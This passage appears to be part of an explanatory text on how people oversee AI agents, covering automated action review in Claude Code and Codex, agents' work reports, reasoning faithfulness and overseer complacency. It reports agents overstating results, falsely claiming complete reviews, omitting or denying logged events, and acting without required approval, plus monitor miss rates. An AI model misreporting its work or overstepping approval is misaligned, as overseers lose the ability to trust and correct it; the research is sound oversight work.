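### Learning rules from past answers

If people won't commit to rules, software could infer them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people whether they would let an assistant share certain data with certain tools, such as passport details with a travel service. The researchers then built a predictor that estimated a person's answers from their earlier ones and from those of people who had answered similarly.

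The predictor got 85.1% of decisions right, though always guessing "yes" would have been right 69% of the time. Its accuracy was only 66.9% with no earlier answers from the person, and 77.7% with answers to one to four earlier questions. It was right 94.4% of the time on the quarter of requests where it was most confident, but automating only those would leave the other three-quarters to the user.

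The predictor also made a dangerous kind of error, wrongly predicting permission for 15.2% of the data that people had refused to share. Wu and colleagues tested it only where people had a settled answer of "always" or "never", but people wanted to be asked again about more than half of the data their tasks needed.

Predicting a person's answer is also different from finding the right one. Participants often shared data that the task didn't need, and a good predictor would learn to do the same. Software can still suggest a rule based on past answers, as long as a person confirms it.

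### How automated review works

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with the judgement of a second model. It is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Each action goes through a fixed order of checks:

1. Standing rules apply first. Auto mode sets aside permissions so broad that they would let almost any command skip the review.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, mostly go ahead.
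3. The second model reviews most of what is left, including commands and requests to outside services.

The reviewing model checks what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want those explanations to lead the reviewer to a bad decision. A quick first pass blocks all uncertain cases, and a slower second pass rechecks the blocked actions. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

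When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return. Approving the prompted action switches auto mode back on.

The review also misses some harmful actions. In Anthropic's test, it let through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had really overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote in May that this kind of protection isn't enough on its own, and suggested also limiting what an agent's tools can do, for example by letting the agent read a database but not change it.

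Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, two of them dangerous. At the measured error rates, the review blocks an average of 1.7 dangerous actions and 4 harmless ones. About 30% of its blocks are therefore correct, which is often enough to make them worth reading. But the review also misses an average of 0.3 dangerous actions per 1,000, which the overseer never sees, and these accumulate over a year of work.

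OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from inside the company. The agent carried out 9,280 of them in an isolated environment where they needed no approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. Without the review, users would have been prompted about all 720. Because isolation had already made approval unnecessary for most actions, a designer should start there. In tests on invented cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, and Trębacz and colleagues caution against treating it as a guarantee of security.

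Automated review has two weaknesses in the customer-accounts job. It compares the agent's actions with the user's request, and the employee did ask for the archiving and approve the definition of "inactive", so it would probably let the agent archive all forty paying customers. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to clarify, so the agent may be less likely to ask whether automatic connections count as use. A designer who turns on automated review should keep the questions about assumptions in the plan, where the employee answers them before the work starts.

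The overseer also has to know when a model is deciding. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and found that it sometimes went ahead without approval, for example by creating an email draft. When they asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. The setting offered no way to turn this behavior off, though the product may have changed since.

### What happened in real sessions

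Whether automated review makes an agent safer depends on what it replaces. Many Claude Code users had already turned off permission prompts or written rules to avoid some of them. Anthropic reports that about half of active command-line users had such rules in June 2026, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command starting with "python", and that one person's rules always let the agent launch another agent with no restrictions.

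Anthropic compared flagged sessions from May and June 2026 and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. "Serious" meant 7 or above on a scale from 0 to 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live company database. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If they flagged a hypothetical 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. The published figures don't rule out these flagging rates.

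The manual sessions may also have involved more systems where a mistake does serious damage, because users chose their own mode and Anthropic had advised them to check high-stakes work by hand. The comparison fits the view that automated review is safer than habitual clicking, but it can't show that switching modes would have prevented the harm.

### What is left for the overseer

Rules and automated review leave the overseer three jobs: setting the limits, deciding the cases that come back, and checking the results. For the customer-accounts job, a designer could divide the decisions like this:

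| Action | What settles it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up accounts, writing drafts | An "allow" rule | Nothing changes outside the agent's own work |
| Archiving accounts on the approved list | An "allow" rule limited to that list | The company can restore an account |
| Something the plan didn't foresee, such as sending bounced notices to billing contacts | Automated review, then the employee | Nobody could have written a rule for it |
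| Sending the 1,200 emails | An "ask" rule, with one question for the whole group | No one can undo it |
| Deleting the customer database | A "never" rule | It is never acceptable |

Customers that Anthropic interviewed set similar limits. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a manager at the health company Garner Health who bars auto mode from approving messages to other people. It also describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode when working on live systems and checks each action by hand, because "you're still responsible for what happens". Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so they don't show what most users do, but even these enthusiasts keep some decisions for themselves.

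When automated review stops the agent from writing to billing contacts, the employee should see what the agent wanted to do, why the reviewer objected and which safer options remain. The employee's approval should cover only those 31 notices. Similarly, an approval typed into a Claude Code conversation has to name the specific action and normally covers it only once.

Checking the results matters more as approval prompts disappear. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and in the morning found three sets of code changes, produced by seven hours of work that nobody had watched.

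## Reviewing what the agent did

An overseer returning to seven hours of unwatched work usually starts with the agent's own account of it. That account is legible if the overseer can tell from it what the agent did and whether the work was right. That requires finding the step that matters, seeing the evidence for it and noticing what is missing.

The trace in the customer-accounts job made all of this hard. Nothing in it linked the search for accounts with no recent login to the payment records that would have exposed the mistake. The agent also never checked for automatic connections, and a reader could notice this only by thinking of automatic connections themselves.

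### Logs nobody reads and summaries that hide errors

A full log leaves nothing out, but it can be very long. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that had to work out which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. An overseer reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read them and check an answer that consists of two city names.

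Passi and Singh recommend "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", which means showing the few cues that let a person recognise a failure in time to act. In a biology laboratory they studied, a researcher checks analyses of how fruit flies walk by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the researcher can see at a glance that something is wrong if the two lines rise and fall together. But the plot doesn't reveal whether the agent has shifted the data by a single video frame, because the lines still look right even though every label describes the wrong moment.

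Most overseers instead get a summary written by the agent. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the final reports from 5,115 real coding sessions with the logs and found that the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The figure is low mostly because the reports are short, and few overseers would want one that listed every action. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover no more than 7% of the log.

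The content of the summaries is more worrying. About a third of the claims asserted an outcome, such as "All tests pass." In that session, the agent had searched the test files but never run a test. The further an agent departed from the original plan, the more closely its summary tended to resemble that plan (a rank correlation of 0.55). An overseer who relies on the summary may therefore miss the largest departures. The comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't show how often summaries gave a false result.

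### Three studies of people checking traces

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington to look for a better layout. Each study used Magentic-UI and had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents.

They began with the existing trace, a list of steps with summaries and screenshots. Of the 16 wrong results already mentioned, one came from nine pizza orders, five from ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten from twelve attempts to compare the prices of aquarium passes and daily tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

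Many participants looked mainly at the final answer. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart when there were two.

The researchers then made three shorter layouts by hand. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second gave the answer in a paragraph, with phrases that opened highlighted screenshots as citations. The third listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could open the full trace at any time.

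| Layout | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23. If the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 59% for the flowchart and from 45% to 81% for the list, so the ranges overlap. A more serious problem is that each layout came with its own tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the errors in the list may have been easier to find. People also spent the most time on the list. The result was a good reason to test the list more fairly, but it was not evidence that the list works.

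In that test, 12 new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with a combined design. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The combined design put the requirements and assumptions beside the trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption jumped to the relevant text and screenshot, and each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

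The effect sizes below express the difference between the designs in standard deviations, so 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | Combined design | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per judgement | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
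| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73%) with the ordinary trace and 37 (77%) with the combined design. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, so the combined design had no measured effect on the detection rate. The gain came entirely from right answers. People rejected two of these with the ordinary trace and none with the combined design.

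That doesn't prove it has no effect. With only 24 wrong answers per design, the true detection rate could be from about 35% to 72%, and the study could easily have missed an improvement from 54% to 70%. The evidence that confidence rose is also weak, because it rests on 11 missed errors per design, the interval barely excludes zero, and this was one of several comparisons. Still, it gives designers a reason to measure confidence as well as accuracy.

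The study does show that a careful layout is not enough by itself. Participants knew their job was to judge the answers, could use the web, and worked with summaries that researchers had prepared. They still missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers.

### How a good-looking trace misleads

Half the participants who compared the three layouts accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable; one wrote that the steps "seem logical". But a sensible process can fail at one step. For example, the right way to find the cost of daily tickets is to read the prices on the aquarium's website and multiply by four visits, yet the total is wrong if the youth price is a guess. A flowchart shows the steps but not the guess, which may be why people caught the fewest errors with it.

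A designer can't solve this by showing only the result. The laboratory that Passi and Singh studied asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the final numbers fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached the numbers. When the method matters, the list of requirements should include it, for example "average each fly separately first".

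Ticks mislead in a different way. In the controlled study, the researchers based each tick on the agent's trace, so the interface showed a green tick even when the trace wrongly indicated that a requirement had been met. This was realistic, because software that builds its checklist from the agent's account would do the same. The overseer then sees an answer and a tick that agree, although both come from the same mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence, but they didn't test a version without them.

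A made-up example shows how little such a tick can be worth. Suppose an agent fails 30% of its requirements, and it ticks 98% of those it met and 90% of those it failed. Among the ticked requirements, the share that it failed is

**(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.98) ≈ 28%**

The tick lowers the chance that a requirement has failed only from 30% to 28%. A tick from an independent check that passed only 10% of the failed requirements would lower it to about 4%, but would look the same on the screen.

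### Whether the report is true

Agents' reports often contain important errors. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

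They also examined 339 claims from cases where a user had challenged the agent and it had admitted the problem. In 69% of these claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though it had usually done real work. One agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the old version. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The agent in the customer-accounts job could report 1,200 delivered emails when the mail service had only accepted them for sending.

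Omissions are harder to spot than false claims. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service. The files were short enough for every model to read in full. A program then checked the tool calls to see which files the agent had opened. It counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

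The agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. About 55% of all runs therefore ended with a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file, and users couldn't tell from the report which kind of review they had received. The 55% rate may not hold for other tasks, because a task with many files gives an agent many chances to skip one.

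Agents sometimes notice a problem while working but leave it out of their report. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) compares agents' statements with independent file-system logs. Agents often mentioned a security risk while working, but most of their final reports omitted it, and some denied events that the logs had recorded.

Software can catch many of the false claims. Yang and colleagues gave a model each report, the records and a guide to common kinds of false claim. The model caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they only asked the same model to find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The researchers had developed the guide and labelled the claims themselves, so the checker might do worse on reports from elsewhere. But it could run before the overseer sees the report,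 so the agent could at least correct some claims first.

### Whether the stated reasoning is true

The reasoning shown in a trace can leave out factors that influenced the agent's choice, but an overseer may still read it as the cause of what the agent did.

Researchers often test this by adding a suggested answer to a question and checking whether the model mentions the suggestion in its reasoning. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, so these figures are a poor guide to current ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also reports cases without suggested answers in which the reasoning left out important parts of the model's decision.

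Stated reasoning can still be informative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links its influence on the answer to the difficulty of the task. An overseer may therefore learn more from the reasoning behind a hard calculation than from that behind a routine choice, such as which date field to search, but the mistake in the customer-accounts job began with a routine choice.

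Reasoning can also look responsible while the agent departs from its instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes models that were instructed to follow a source document. In 65% of its reasoning on one set of sources, a Claude model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without saying so. Someone who didn't know the instruction could mistake the Claude model's reasoning for sensible caution, so the interface should keep the original request visible beside the reasoning.

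The agent's reasoning is most useful for deciding where to look. If the agent writes that it wasn't sure which payments to count, the overseer has a good reason to open the billing records, but has to settle the question from those records rather than from the agent's reasoning.

### Software that looks for unmentioned decisions

Checking a claim against a record is easier than finding a decision that nobody mentioned. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, published in October 2026, measures how well models do the harder job. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each:

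- **Gaps in the requirements:** the researchers deleted 484 conditions from documents describing software. The monitoring model had to find what the software did that the documents no longer specified.
- **Hidden changes:** they made 500 changes that broke documented behaviour but still passed the existing tests, such as accepting similar answers where the document required exact matches.
- **Real sessions:** in the 100 coding sessions described earlier, the monitor had to point to the evidence for the decision that needed checking as well as identify it.

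The researchers also tried using an ordinary program to make long records easier to use. It groups the entries in a session by what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported, and links each group to the original entries. The monitor reads this version instead of the raw log. Because the program doesn't use a model, it can't add a false summary, but it can group entries badly.

On the real sessions, organising the record helped all eight models find the evidence. The best model cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of sessions, up from 55% with the raw log. Models also seem to have some of the same trouble with long logs as people do. For three models, the average success rate with raw logs fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. With organised records, it was 53% in the longest third.

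False alarms are a bigger problem for an overseer. In a separate test, half the sessions contained a decision worth raising. With organised records, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of those sessions but also 84% of the others, while GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16% respectively. If only one session in ten contained such a decision, GLM-5.3 would raise about 20 alarms in 100 sessions, of which about five would be correct. Luna would raise 85, of which about nine would be correct.

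The researchers also built the method into Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on real failures. In one, Codex had to choose between two settings without knowing whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases found) mattered more. Without the review, it chose the setting that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% but cut recall from 100% to 33%. With the review on, it asked the user before choosing. In all five tasks, Codex disclosed the problem only when the review was on. The researchers selected the tasks themselves and ran each version once, so the results show that such a review can work, but not how often. None of the experiments measured whether people made better decisions with the monitor's help.

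### Designing the review

The overseer's screen can start from the requirements instead of the agent's steps. For the customer-accounts job, suppose the employee has removed the forty paying customers from the list and the agent has finished. The review could look like this:

| Requirement or assumption | Status | Record that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Every owner receives one notice | Contradicted: 31 of 1,160 emails bounced | The mail service's delivery log |
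| Nobody on the list has paid in the past three months | Not found: 18 accounts have no payment record | The billing system's search results |
| Notices go to the account's owner | Assumed by the agent | None; the employee has to decide |
| The agent archives only accounts on the approved list | Confirmed: 1,160 of 1,160 | The customer database's change history |

The list puts problems first and can keep confirmed items collapsed. The requirements should come from the request and the approved plan, because if the agent writes them afterwards, it may leave out the ones it didn't meet. Each row should open the relevant part of the trace, because participants in the layout comparison found a list without that context confusing.

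Each status should come from a record that the agent did not write. Here, a program can compare the approved list with the database's change history and add the tick. If only the agent's statement supports a claim, the row should read "Reported by the agent, not checked". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and marking claims that no action verified. "All tests pass" would then carry a warning unless the log contained a test run.

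A link to a record is useful only if the record supports the whole claim. Yang and colleagues recommend that a report name the version it concerns, the conditions under which it was checked, the supporting record and what remains unverified. The agent with the plugin could have reported that the plugin started with a stand-in program but that nobody had tried it with the real one. That report would still have credited the work done. An agent that avoids false claims by reporting almost nothing would be no more useful to the overseer.

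The review also needs a separate place for what the agent looked for and didn't find. An employee may be able to find a missing payment record but has to correct a wrong one, so the review should distinguish "not found" from "contradicted". Participants in the layout comparison asked for this distinction, and one praised the list because it was the only layout that showed what the agent had failed to find. A program can also count what the agent never opened, as Smyth and colleagues did, and display "Opened 212 of 240 files" regardless of what the agent reports. Comparing the agent's actions with the plan can show which approved steps have no matching action and which actions nobody planned.

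These proposals still need testing with people. The one controlled study of a requirements list found no gain in detection, but its ticks only repeated what the agent had reported, so it doesn't show whether a list based on independent records would help. Such a list would still omit any requirement nobody had thought of, such as checking for automatic connections, so the accounts themselves should be one click away from the list.

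## Keeping the overseer attentive and able to judge

Opening the list of accounts helps only if the employee notices a customer who shouldn't be on it. That takes attention and knowledge of the customers, and an agent that does most of the work well can weaken both.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge described this problem in process plants and cockpits. Engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. The better the machine works, the less practice the operator gets. Yet taking over requires more skill than ordinary work, because something has already gone wrong.

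Overseers' knowledge also fades when they stop doing the work themselves. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how an industrial plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the people monitoring automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which later operators would never acquire. Similarly, an employee who closed accounts by hand for years has probably come across customers who never log in but use the service daily, while someone hired after the agent took over may never have seen one.

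Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An overseer who answers an agent's question between two phone calls hasn't had that preparation, so the agent has to include the context in its question.

Overseers can't realistically watch an agent constantly. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. A traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". An overseer can also tick boxes on a checklist without paying attention.

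People using an imperfect automated aid, including experts, miss problems the aid fails to flag, and training and instructions have not prevented this, according to a review cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. Software should therefore watch for rare events during a seven-hour run and alert the overseer when it finds one. Someone then has to check that the alarm still works, as Bainbridge pointed out.

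Bainbridge also thought monitoring could be an "impossible task". A company automates decisions because the computer makes them better than a person, then asks a person to check them. The person can't repeat the computer's work and can judge only whether the result is acceptable. An employee checking 1,200 database lookups has this problem, but not one reviewing a decision that depends on what the employee knows about the customers.

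### What happens to unused skill

The closest evidence on loss of skill comes from medicine. Gan and Gan describe a study of colonoscopies at several hospitals that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After the AI was introduced, the detection rate in procedures done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences in patients or effort could explain some of the drop. In simulator tests, airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires. Oversight consists almost entirely of thinking, so overseers' skills may be especially likely to fade.

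A sensible company can let its staff get worse at catching errors. Gan and Gan model a company that pays for staff practice and also uses an automated checker. A better checker leaves fewer errors for skilled staff to catch while it works, so the company pays for less practice. In one numerical example, a company with a weak checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a strong checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. These figures come from a model, not from real companies, but a company that adopts automated review of its AI agents' actions faces the same incentive.

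Retraining after a failure takes time, so the company needs some skill in reserve:

**starting skill = skill needed ÷ (share kept each period)^(periods of loss before training takes effect)**

If staff lose 10% of their skill each month and new training only takes effect in the fourth month, they lose skill for three months and must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37 times the skill they need. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such a decline can happen unnoticed long before any failure gets through.

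### Errors that nothing signals

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people check an agent's finished work. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks despite containing an error in the other two. Participants could read, edit and run the code or question the agent, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

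The study has usable outcomes for 71 silent errors, and participants fixed 28 of them (39%). The researchers traced how each attempt ended:

| How the attempt ended | Silent errors |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The participant checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
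| The participant produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the error | 28 |

In nearly all the attempts, participants checked more than the study required, but often the extra checks could not have exposed the error. In one task, the agent's code for adding up customers' bills ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

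Participants rarely suspected that they had missed an error. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 for the errors they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed. An interface question about what overseers checked may therefore be more informative than one about how sure they are, though the study didn't test either question.

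Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They were also not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the error, compared with 43% where they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that treats clicks and keystrokes as signs of attention could therefore interrupt people while they are thinking hard. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

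More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent errors. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with agents showed no such association. The beginner and advanced groups are small and participants rated their own skill, but the pattern supports Bainbridge's argument that a supervisor needs to know the work itself, which practice in delegating may not teach.

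Feedback may also help. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, and the share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before but targeted them better. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted, since participants fixed 75% of the errors in the billing task but only 8% in a task about overlapping classes. The tasks were also short, and four of the six contained an error, which gave people more reason to be suspicious than most office work does.

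### Does a visible failure wake people up?

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Their alertness seemed to wear off after a single success. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and there are good reasons not to claim more.

Twelve people produced the 24 results, and six produced the other 11. Even if every result were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap, at about 31% to 69% and 2% to 38%. The true uncertainty is larger because results from the same person are not independent. A test that allowed for this gave p = 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The two counts also add up to one success fewer than the study's total, and if the missing success belonged to the smaller group, that group's rate would double to 18%.

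The size of the drop is also hard to explain. When the silent error came before the visible failure in a round, participants fixed it 39% of the time. If the failure made people alert and the alertness then wore off, that rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. A success after a failure might make people too trusting, but six people who happened to do badly could produce the same result. Participants fixed 40% of all the silent errors that followed a visible failure, almost the same as the rate before one.

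The result justifies a larger experiment, but not making an agent fail on purpose to keep people attentive. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system if someone artificially raised its failure rate. Planted errors are more useful as an occasional test of the overseer.

### Watching an agent can narrow attention

Overseers can also miss problems because they look only where the agent is working. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this with websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example by ticking a consent box in advance. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and oversaw an agent, Operator, on eight others. They watched recordings of the agent and could pause them or skip the task if they disagreed with its actions.

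People avoided manipulation more often overall when overseeing the agent than when working alone, with the average rate of avoidance rising from 72% to 85%. Of the 16 kinds of manipulation, they avoided ten more often, four equally often and two less often. For boxes ticked in advance, the rate rose from 33% to 80%. However, the agent had avoided many of the manipulations by itself, and people often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected. Ending a task had no consequences for them in the study, whereas at work the task would still need doing.

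People also noticed manipulation slightly less often when overseeing the agent, reporting none in 66% of those tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices, and eight kept switching between its written plan and the recording.

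The difference between 59% and 66% is small, but the interviews show how it could arise. An agent's screen shows the path it took, so a person following along sees few of the alternatives. The interface should therefore show the main options the agent rejected. One participant asked to see the top three choices. In the customer-accounts job, the interface could show a few accounts that narrowly missed the list next to a few that narrowly made it.

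### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick judgement and make the overseer think about the problem before accepting the agent's work. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. Some saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to choose before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it.

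| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient across all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient despite a wrong suggestion, but they still did much worse than people without the AI. It also did not significantly improve accuracy across all questions. Based on the averages, people subject to cognitive forcing appear to have done slightly worse when the AI was right, with about 67% correct compared with 72%. If a similar trade-off applied to an agent that is wrong once in 500 actions, using cognitive forcing on every action would cause more mistakes than it prevented. It could still be worthwhile before an irreversible action, where a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary refusal.

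The three versions of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that committing to an answer first works better than waiting. People preferred and trusted the designs with which they did worst when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Cognitive forcing helped people find the right ingredient whether or not they enjoyed demanding thought, but only those who did also became significantly better at choosing the whole replacement.

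Ghosh and colleagues reduced overreliance by asking participants about a plan's assumptions, which is also a form of cognitive forcing. For each step, participants had to pick out the assumptions behind it from a list that included a false one. The researchers assigned people to groups in turn, but the group with these questions ended up with 45 people and the group without any questions had 60, so more people seem to have dropped out of the group with questions. If the least patient left, those who remained would look more careful than a typical user.

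A designer can combine the two ideas by asking the employee for a prediction before revealing the agent's answer. The employee would see ten accounts with their logins, payments and automatic connections, decide which are inactive, and then compare their answers with the agent's. This avoids anchoring, the tendency to agree with a judgement one has already seen. The software should pick accounts whose records conflict, because a random ten would probably include none of the forty paying customers.

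### Breaks, rotation and practice

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends changes to how overseers' work is organized as well as to the interface, including enforced breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. It is a position paper that draws on research from other fields, so these changes still need testing on people who oversee agents.

These measures all have drawbacks. A 30-second pause before one serious approval is trivial, but a pause before each of sixty prompts adds up to half an hour and gives people another reason to turn the prompts off. Rotation lets people rest, but someone new then has to catch up. If an overseer needs 15 minutes to understand a job and then watches it for 30, the company pays for 45 minutes of work to get 30 minutes of oversight. It is better to rotate between jobs than in the middle of one.

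People produce less while practising, because they work more slowly without the agent. Some industries already require practice. In the United States, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings within the previous 90 days. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assign the oversight of high-risk systems to competent, trained people but, as Gan and Gan point out, doesn't specify how those people stay competent when AI does the routine work.

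Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator if that was impractical. In the customer-accounts job, the employee could sort twenty accounts a week without the agent, including some difficult past cases. Simulated cases can't cover problems nobody has thought of, so the exercise should teach general methods, such as comparing two independent records, rather than a list of known mistakes.

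### Keeping the person working on the substance

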